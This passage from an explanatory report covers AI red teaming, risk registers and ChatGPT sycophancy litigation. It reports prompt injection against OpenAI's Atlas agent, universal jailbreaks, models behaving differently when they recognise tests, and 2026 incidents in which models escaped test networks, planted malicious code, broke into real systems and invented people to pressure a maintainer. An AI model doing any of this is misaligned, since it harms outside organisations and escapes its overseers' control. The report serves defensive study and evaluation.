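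Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers people who might be vulnerable, so it does not contradict an estimate of how many people show signs in a given week.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. An organisation with a risk register would add an entry for each at this point. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows how much the tests were needed. On deliberately difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5, released before either test was standard, scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, where 1 is perfect. The October version scored 0.976 and 0.926.

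Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements, so a near-perfect automated score shows that the model follows OpenAI's guides closely but doesn't establish that clinicians would approve of nearly every answer.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

| Promise in April or May 2025 | Public evidence |
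|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, which implies that it measured this |
| Let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good | Two related tests joined the standard safety set in October 2025, but this does not show that a low score stops a release |
| Offer early testing to volunteers in some cases | OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations mentions none |
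| Explain the known limits of smaller updates | OpenAI published test scores for the October 2025 update, including a slight decline on extremism |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Neither post on the April update explains how |
| Let users choose a personality | Users could do so by late 2025 |

The evidence is strongest for changes that users can see or that produce a published score. Most of it comes from OpenAI, although some outsiders also found improvements. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

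Commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful, but people had also returned more often with HH.

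Memory also remains a concern. In May 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that it broadly increased sycophancy. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

In 2026 OpenAI described summaries that help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. The safeguard therefore did not spoil ordinary conversations, but a company relying on such preferences would have had no reason to keep it.

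### The lawsuits

Raine's case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which included 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families argue that OpenAI put emotional intimacy before safety and that this makes ChatGPT a defective product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The court has not yet decided the question.

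One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI added its new tests. It alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is accurate, the later safeguards failed at least once, but a single case can't show how often they fail.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and of releasing models without enough testing. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase use and build dependency. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 describes a mistake in interpreting feedback, so the states would have to show that the company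 meant to make users dependent or knowingly accepted the risk.

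## How is red teaming repeated, and what do later rounds find?

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, two problems that had come to light in use, to its standard safety tests for later models. Red teams similarly retest known faults in every round, then look for unreported ones. The term "red team" comes from early nineteenth-century war games, in which Prussian officers used blue pieces for their own troops and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

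### The steps of a round

A red team can't test everything, so it starts each round by choosing scenarios. Good candidates come from the organisation's own incidents and near misses, from reports by users and other affected people, and from new research on how AI systems fail. Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, first asks what damage a product could do where customers will use it, and then how that damage could come about (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story. The model's abilities also matter, because testing whether a small model with little knowledge of chemistry can help with weapons may be a waste of time.

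The team also decides whom to imitate. Bullwinkel and colleagues imitate both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. They think the same harmful answer is probably worse when a user gets it by accident. In the pharmacy example, the mother who typed her child's weight in pounds wasn't attacking anything, so a red team that imitated only attackers would probably have missed the fault.

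Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends writing down, for each scenario, what would count as success and how the organisation expects to detect the attempt. The round then tests the monitoring as well as the chatbot, so the team could find, for example, both that the chatbot gave a wrong dose and that no alarm went off.

Next, the team reruns the regression suite. Answers vary, so each prompt needs several runs. Suppose an old fault has returned and affects one answer in ten. A single run would miss it nine times out of ten, but the chance that at least one of 22 runs catches it is

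1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

With 50 runs, the chance is 99.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times when they checked an image generator for gender bias, and labelled the pictures by hand.

Red teams use both people and automated tools to search for new faults. Microsoft's red team built a free program called PyRIT, which produces variations of a prompt, holds long conversations with the system and grades the answers. It can test far more cases than people could, and it helps estimate how often a fault occurs. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI graders work well only for simple judgements, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. They needed experts to judge answers about medicine or computer security.

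People are also better at judging how an answer would affect someone who is upset. Microsoft's team has tested chatbots by posing as users who had lost a relative or intended to harm themselves. It has also worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. Testers who read disturbing material all day need to be able to stop, and some will need support.

Staff then score each fault for severity and frequency. Using the same severity scale as for user reports helps engineers prioritize both kinds of finding fairly. Frequency takes more care, because a red team triggers a fault far more often than users do. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose in 20% of the red team's attempts that leave out the unit, and that 1 in 500 real conversations leaves it out. The fault would affect about 1 conversation in 2,500, or nearly one a day for a deployer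 with 2,000 daily conversations. The true figure may be lower if the red team chose unusually confusing wording.

At Microsoft, the red team only finds faults, and the product teams fix them. The repair may not involve the model. In one product that processed video, the weakness was outdated ordinary software, so engineers updated it and cut it off from the internal network. Amazon lists failing to see findings through to repair as a common mistake, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if the faults it finds aren't fixed.

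In the last step, the retest, engineers rerun the prompts that exposed the fault, along with new variations of them and the whole regression suite, because a fix can break something else. They should also include harmless questions, since a chatbot that has become more careful about doses may start refusing to say whether to take a tablet with food. Engineers then add the prompts that exposed the new faults to the suite.

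### What the regression suite misses

A regression suite tests only for faults that somebody has already found. Suppose the pharmacy starts letting customers send photographs of medicine labels. The chatbot could pass every stored prompt and still misread the photographs, because none of the prompts contains one. A perfect score would show only that the old faults had probably not returned.

Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same argument about safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. Benchmarks measure harms that people already had in mind when they wrote the questions. When language models became more persuasive, Microsoft's team had to think about what a criminal could do with this, and built a demonstration of an automated scam to find out. Running the old benchmark more often would not have led the team to test for such a scam.

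A suite can also become less useful if engineers train a model on the stored prompts, because the model may learn to handle those prompts and keep the underlying fault. One precaution is to withhold some prompts from the engineers and compare the model's results on the two sets. If the model passes 98% of the prompts the engineers have seen but only 80% of the ones they haven't, the repair doesn't fully extend to new prompts.

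The suite is still needed because people looking for new faults rarely go back over old ones. Without it, an organisation might not notice that an update had undone an earlier repair. Unlike a full round, the suite also takes little effort to run after every change.

### How often to repeat a round

Two large suppliers have published advice for customers who build agents, but only Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* includes numbers.

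| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tests | Quarterly for high-risk agents, half-yearly for others | On a schedule that matches each agent's risk, with no figure |
| Tests after changes | After significant changes, such as a new model or tool connection | Automated scans at every deployment |
| Scenarios | The original set plus any developed since the last test | A library that covers known risks of agents and models |
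| Use of results | Compare with earlier results to find trends | Follow each finding to repair and update alarms |

Microsoft calls its intervals a reasonable starting point. Neither company cites an experiment comparing organisations that tested every three months with others that tested every six, so these figures are judgements. A team that tested a high-risk agent every two months, or every four, would not contradict any evidence. Both companies also sell tools for the automated tests they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in customers testing often, though the advice may still be good.

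The word "test" also has somewhat different meanings on the two pages. Microsoft's schedule is mainly for automated scans, which its software can start by itself. AWS separates continuous scanning from less frequent exercises led by people. A quarterly scan is not necessarily a full round of red teaming, with new scenarios, human testers and retested repairs.

Other guidance gives no specific interval for repeating red teaming. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop with people from universities, government and companies that tracking changes over time requires regular red teaming. NIST, as described earlier, leaves the interval to each organisation. After some of its own tests went wrong in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledged in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted a risk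 with earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. This is a reason to review a test plan whenever capabilities change, regardless of the schedule.

For a product that changes every few weeks, the changes will prompt most of the tests, and regularly scheduled tests will matter little. Scheduled tests matter more for a chatbot that stays the same for a year, because people will have found new ways to attack it even if its answers haven't changed.

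### What repeated testing has found

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons and five case studies from them. They found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that the most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses in the system around the model. One model that accepted text and pictures had much weaker safeguards for pictures.

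The review is the team's account of its own work. It is good evidence of the kinds of fault that red teams find, but it doesn't count the faults found in first and later rounds, so it can't show how quickly repeated rounds reduce them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated red teaming of Phi-3, a family of small language models. Microsoft used what it calls break-fix cycles, in which the red team attacks the model and engineers repair it, repeating until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect several rounds to make attacks harder than a single round would, partly because a repair can introduce a new risk that only the next round will reveal. Their argument is sensible, but it is based on experience, without a comparison group.

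The team later tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although the last stage of training had used only English, the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. In the Singapore exercise described earlier, however, stereotypes were more common in regional languages. The two exercises tested different models for different faults, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for languages with less training data. An organisation should therefore test each language it serves instead of relying on either result.

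Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the cycles to produce an unbreakable system. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will elicit it. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

#### Hours of expert work

A red team can directly measure how much work it takes to break a system's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts searched each system for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests, here about the misuse of biology. The first system took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

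This is some of the clearest published evidence that safeguards can improve, but it covers only one attempt on each of two systems. AISI doesn't name the systems, so an outsider can't tell whether one developer improved its product or two developers put in different amounts of effort. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas. AISI found much less progress in other areas, and basic, publicly available techniques still worked against some recent systems.

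AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and that more capable models were hardly any harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend on how much work the developer had put into its defences. A deployer therefore shouldn't skip a round just because its supplier has moved to a more capable model.

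#### Continuous testing of a released agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported in October that people on social media were already showing successful attacks on it. These attacks hid instructions in material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection.

In December, OpenAI described its response in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It had trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes an attack, a simulator works out how the agent would react, and the attacking model uses the result to improve its next attempt. The attacking model has an advantage over real attackers because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

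The system found a new class of attacks, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all users.

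OpenAI was now repeatedly finding weaknesses, fixing them and retesting while people were using the product. This probably reveals some emergent risks sooner than a quarterly test would. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. A model trained against one attacker may have learned mainly to resist that attacker, and testing this requires a different one. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved.

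#### Anthropic's contest with its own bug bounty

Anthropic runs bug bounties in which hundreds of people try to get past its *classifiers*, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat all these participants combined at finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the deadline was 1 January 2027 and the company was only moderately confident of meeting it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, lists the goal among its plans for when AI can do the work of large research teams.

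Anthropic reported in October that it had met the aim early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. Both used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which makes 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

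That is a strong result, and the speed matters most for repeated rounds, because an organisation can wait two days before every update but can't run a three-month bounty each time. However, the comparison covers only classifiers for biological weapons, while the aim also included chemical ones. It also compares only the best entry for each question, so a crowd may still find a greater variety of weaknesses. Even if the 24 comparisons were independent, the result would be consistent with people winning up to about 12% of such contests, by the rule of three. They were probably not independent, because each question appeared three times.

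Anthropic also chose the measure and judged the result, and it plans to publish a fuller account. It used the automated system to answer questions it had already thought of. A company that copied the idea would have good reason to keep its bounty open, because outsiders may report dangers the company had not considered.

### Comparing one round with the next

A red team may find fewer faults in a later round because it spent less time looking, rather than because the system has become safer. For example, if a team finds 30 faults in 100 hours in spring and 15 in 40 hours in autumn, the rate has risen from 0.30 to 0.375 faults an hour, so faults have become slightly easier to find. Even the hourly rates mean little if the autumn team had more experience or was testing a new feature.

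The lack of an agreed standard makes this worse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The companies had not disclosed all of their methods. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed there were no best practices for red teaming, and some people use the term for almost any test of what a model can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues also list standardisation as an open question, but warn that a single scheme can be too restrictive.

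An organisation can at least make its own rounds comparable by splitting each one in two. In the first part, it uses the same scenarios, number of attempts and grading rules every time, and uses those results to track change over time. In the second part, testers are free to try anything they like. CSET suggests also testing a version of the model without safeguards to show how much the safeguards contribute, and measuring how much testers have to change a prompt to get past each new version.

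Two testers working separately can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first one's faults, so she probably found about half of all of them:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the testers found 25 different faults, which leaves about five still to be found. The method, which biologists also use to estimate the size of animal populations, assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both testers will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so more than five faults probably remain.

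Repeated red teaming cannot prove that a model is safe, even if every round finds no weaknesses. CSET points out that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none, yet people often take the statement that a company has red-teamed a model as a promise that the model is safe.

#### Testing more than the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams focus on the model and neglect the people, software and organisation around it. Military red teaming was meant to challenge a whole plan, including its assumptions. They propose doing the same for AI at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During maintenance, it might check whether staff receive so many false alarms that they would ignore a real one.

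This objection applies fully to a test that sends prompts to a model and counts bad answers, but less to Microsoft's operations, many of which attack a complete product. Even those might not reveal that a pharmacist trusts the chatbot too much to check a dose. Majumdar and colleagues have not tested their scheme, and it would take far more time than most deployers have. A small company could start with one extra exercise a year, in which staff follow an invented wrong dose through the whole organisation to see who would notice it.

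CSET suggests supplementing red teaming with a limited release to a small group of users, because they will do things that testers would not. OpenAI gave HH a limited release, and the users liked it. Such a release helps only if somebody examines more than the users' ratings.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distinguish a test from real use, so they may not meet red teams' usual assumption that a system behaves the same way in both. AISI ran into this problem when it tested whether models would undermine safety research. Two newer models refused to help with such research much less often than earlier ones, but AISI could not rule out that models behaved differently because they detected the evaluation.

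Such a result has two possible explanations. The newer models may have improved, in which case the developer can be a little less cautious. Or they may behave well because they detected the test, in which case the developer should stay as cautious as before, since the result is weak evidence of how the models behave in real use.

Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if they had believed that real people were involved, or they might have convinced themselves that the real internet was a simulation too, as an earlier model seems to have done.

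The simplest check is to compare the runs in which a model mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't. If it behaves well only when it mentions a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. The check can miss runs in which the model recognises a test without saying so, because models do not put everything that affects their behaviour into words.

Researchers can also change the evidence a model sees and observe how it responds. Anthropic resumed its incident transcripts from points in the middle, after editing what the model could see to make the setting look more or less real. It also examined the model's internal activity for signs that its stated belief was incomplete, but this gave only weak evidence. More realistic tests would also help, but the realism has to come from the details of the task because connecting a test to real systems is dangerous.

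The best reply may be to rely less on tests. Conversations from actual use show how a model behaves outside tests, so the reports and conversation analysis described earlier are a useful check on red teaming as well as a source of scenarios for it.

### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

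| | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the internet | Open by mistake, although the models had been told there was none | Open on purpose |
| Extent | Four incidents, in seven runs | 19 actions outside the limits, in 10 of 122 runs |
| Models | Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early Opus 4.6 and an internal model | Mythos 5 (17 actions) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2 actions) |
| How it came to light | A search of old transcripts | An alert about unusual network traffic |
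| Longest detection delay | About seven months | About three days |

Both organisations were testing how well models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately switched off safeguards that normal customers get. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

#### The misconfigured tests

In four exercises built by the same outside company, Anthropic's models were supposed to find hidden text on a practice network, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

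Anthropic first explained the models' behavior by saying they had believed the simulation was still running, as they had written in their reasoning. In September it said this claim was too strong. The models had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real and had tended to interpret it in whichever way let them continue. When researchers edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

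The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents mainly to how the tests were supplied, since one outside company had built them all. The models got out because the network was misconfigured, and they then acted recklessly. Anthropic agrees that a properly closed network would have prevented the incidents. But it would also have hidden how the models behave when they reach real systems.

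Anthropic's first search for the incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for a closer look by a Claude model, and found nothing else as serious. Before July, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished.

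#### AISI's open connection

AISI had left the internet open so that models could download tools. It tested seven models on two practice networks. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went outside the limits, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm, but thought that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

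Some task descriptions contained a mistake that made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, which may have led the models to look elsewhere. The mistake can't fully explain their behavior, because models also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

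#### Remedies

Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and then set rules for the organisations that run them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to do the following:

- Keep the internet closed by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close supervision, and repair any gaps it finds.
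- Make sure that the task has a solution within the rules.
- State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond the limits.

AISI is making similar changes. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and it is building monitoring that can block an action during a test. Both organisations asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

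Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors that block actions live reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything in it as unreal. Monitors should therefore also check evidence that the model doesn't write, such as network traffic.

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted any of this. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules, but it has now added one to its standard tests. In this exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

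Many deployers will test agents that can send messages or spend money, though few will test a model's hacking skills. If the pharmacy connected its chatbot to the ordering system, a red team testing the live version could send real medicine to someone's address. The team should use test accounts and a copy of the ordering system, and someone should check before each round that the copy isn't connected to the real system.

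## How is a risk register kept up to date?

After a round of red teaming, an organisation repairs some faults and decides to accept others. It keeps a risk register so that people can remember which faults it accepted, why, and what would change that decision.

### The fields of an entry

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) sets out a register template for NIST. Most of the template, written for cybersecurity, also works for AI. But it measures damage to the organisation, so it has no field for the people harmed. An AI register needs that field because a resident may lose her rent money after a council gives her wrong advice, even if the council loses nothing.

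| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Description | Gives a cause, an event and a consequence, so that staff can check whether it is happening |
| People harmed | Separates losses to the public from losses to the organisation |
| Likelihood | Estimates how often the harm occurs, on the same basis for every entry |
| Severity | Estimates how bad one case would be |
| Safeguards | Lists the measures in place and those planned |
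| Remaining risk | Rates the risk with the safeguards working, which shows whether more is needed |
| Owner | Names the person who answers for the entry |
| Evidence | Lists the tests, samples and reports behind the scores, so that a later reviewer can check them |
| Triggers | Lists the events and measurements that reopen the entry early |
| Next review date | Catches entries that no trigger has reopened |

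It is easy to describe a risk too vaguely for anyone to estimate its likelihood. Quinn and colleagues give the example of someone who says, "I'm worried about floods". People can estimate the likelihood of a more specific risk, such as a hurricane flooding the data centre, damaging the file servers and interrupting the business.

The organisation then chooses whether to reduce the risk, avoid it by dropping the activity, pass part of the cost to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it. An accepted risk stays in the register because it still needs monitoring. Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping the longer reasoning in a separate record linked to the entry, so the register stays short enough to read.

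### One entry in four versions

Suppose a city council runs a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they can claim. It handles 500 conversations a day in six languages, and 3% of them are in Polish. Like many organisations, the council scores each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two.

| Level | Likelihood (share of conversations with the fault) | Severity (loss to one household) |
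|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under £10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | £10 to £100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | £100 to £1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 5 | Over 1 in 10 | Over £10,000 |

The council's rules also let the owner, who is the head of benefits, raise a score alone, but the director of resources must approve opening an entry or lowering a score. Any entry that scores 15 or more goes to the chief executive. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* (2025), the UK government's guide for public bodies, similarly calls for agreed criteria for passing risks upwards and for validation at the appropriate level.

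The description reads: "The chatbot names the wrong benefit, the resident misses the deadline for the right one, and the household loses several months of support." The severity of this harm stays at 4 throughout. The triggers are a new model version, a change in benefit rules and five complaints about wrong advice.

| | 23 February 2026 | 18 May | 15 June | 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for this version | Launch on 2 March | Complaints | Red-team round | Retest of the fix |
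| People harmed | Residents who claim benefits | Residents, perhaps Polish speakers most | Mainly Polish speakers | Residents who claim benefits |
| Evidence | 300 English questions, none answered wrongly | 11 confirmed complaints; 3 wrong answers in a random sample of 500 conversations | 40 of 200 Polish questions answered wrongly; 1 of 1,000 in the other languages | 600 new Polish questions, none answered wrongly |
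| Likelihood | 2 | 3 | Polish 5, others 3 | 3 in all languages |
| Score | 8 | 12 | Polish 20, others 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards | Link to the official rules under each answer | Adds a warning to check with staff before claiming | Polish answers switched off; interpreters by phone | Approved list of Polish benefit names; Polish answers back on |
| Remaining risk | 8 | 12 | Polish 4, others 12 | 12 |
| Next review | 31 August | 15 June | 20 July | 19 October |
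| Approved by | Director of resources | Head of benefits | Chief executive | Director of resources |

The likelihood level in February was partly a guess. By the rule of three, 300 clean answers rule out only failure rates above 1%, so the true level could have been 3. The test also covered only one of the six languages.

By 18 May the chatbot had held about 38,500 conversations and the council had confirmed 11 complaints, or 1 in 3,500. Most people who receive wrong advice never complain, so staff did not rely on this rate, which would have left the likelihood at 2. They checked 500 random conversations and found three wrong answers, a rate of 0.6%. Two of those three were in Polish, as were three of the 11 complaints. These numbers were too small to be conclusive, but they were a good reason for the head of benefits to order a red-team round in every language. She did not lower the score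 for the new warning because nobody had tested whether residents follow it.

The red team used questions from real conversations. It found that the chatbot had been using the same Polish phrase for two different housing payments. The overall failure rate was

0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.1% ≈ 0.7%

which agrees with the sample and is still level 3. A single score for all residents would therefore have stayed at 12 while one Polish conversation in five went wrong. The council split the entry, and the score of 20 took it to the chief executive. Switching off the Polish answers cut the remaining risk to 4, but it also took the service away from Polish speakers. The chatbot had by then given them about 300 wrong answers, so staff searched the logs for people they could still help.

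In July, engineers gave the chatbot a list of approved Polish names for each benefit. The red team then tried 600 new questions and found no errors, which puts the failure rate below 0.5%. This result supports a likelihood of 3, but not the 2 the council had assumed at launch. A risk manager who had not worked on the repair checked the retest, and the director then approved the reduced score. The final score is higher than the launch score, even though the chatbot has improved, because it is based on evidence rather than an assumption.

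### Where new entries come from

User reports often add evidence to an existing entry, as the complaints about benefits did. A report needs a new entry if it describes a different cause or different victims. For example, the entry on wrong advice would not cover a resident's complaint that the chatbot had asked about her immigration status. Red-team findings should also go into the register when engineers can't fully fix the problem or the organisation decides that a fix would cost too much.

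Incidents at similar organisations are another source of entries for the register, and Quinn and colleagues advise including them. Searching a public database by category can miss cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but has applied none of them to all of its incidents. A council would do better to search for words like "benefits" and "chatbot" as well.

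#### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Risk catalogues help with problems that nobody has reported yet. The largest is the AI Risk Repository, a free database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Version 4, released on 4 December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the database's size as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. In August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed version 4 as the latest.

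The repository classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after deployment. It also sorts the risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Few organisations have time to read all 1,725 entries, but a small team can go through the 24 subdomains in an afternoon and check whether the register has an entry for each and, if not, why. One subdomain is "Unequal performance across groups". If the council had checked its register for that risk in February, it might have tested the chatbot in Polish before launch.

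Using a combined catalogue is safer than relying on a single framework. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported in 2024 that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. But the repository has limits. One person has extracted and classified the risks in each update since version 2, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The team planned quarterly updates for 2025 but released two. The number of entries under a heading reflects how often researchers have written about a risk, and is weak evidence of how likely that risk is in a particular council.

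#### The gap between listed risks and recorded harms

A deployer might instead start from its supplier's documentation. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well such documents match the harms that occur. In July 2024, they collected 461,181 model cards, the pages where developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks. Of those sections, 96% were exact copies of others, and about 85% had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank.

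The researchers extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest. They compared them with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
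| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Malicious use accounts for more than five times as large a share of incidents as it does of the risks developers list. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. A register copied from model cards would probably have many entries on bias and accuracy and very few on how criminals might use the system. The council's register might have no entry for fraudsters who set up a copy of the chatbot to collect residents' bank details.

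The incidents come mostly from news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow loss of privacy, so the percentages may be skewed. Many of the model cards are copies, so a few popular texts have a large effect on the figures. The AI model that did the classifying agreed with human labels about 83% of the time and had particular trouble with malicious use, though these errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 4% and 22%. The developers on Hugging Face range from large companies to hobbyists, so the results may not describe the leading laboratories.

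Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues also found many descriptions too vague to use, such as "makes mistakes". They recommend that every description include at least the situation in which the harm might occur.

### Risk reports written in prose

Some developers of the most advanced models publish reports that serve much the same purpose as a risk register. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to explain what its models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains. The policy lists four threats: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

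The headings in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, resemble register fields. Each threat has a description of how harm could occur, a list of safeguards, the changes since the last report, an overall assessment and a look ahead. Anthropic gives its ratings in words. In April, for example, it rated the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

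ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the main changes in that report. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also corrected its earlier rating for known kinds of weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. This seems to be the gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could not have made this correction openly if it had overwritten its old ratings.

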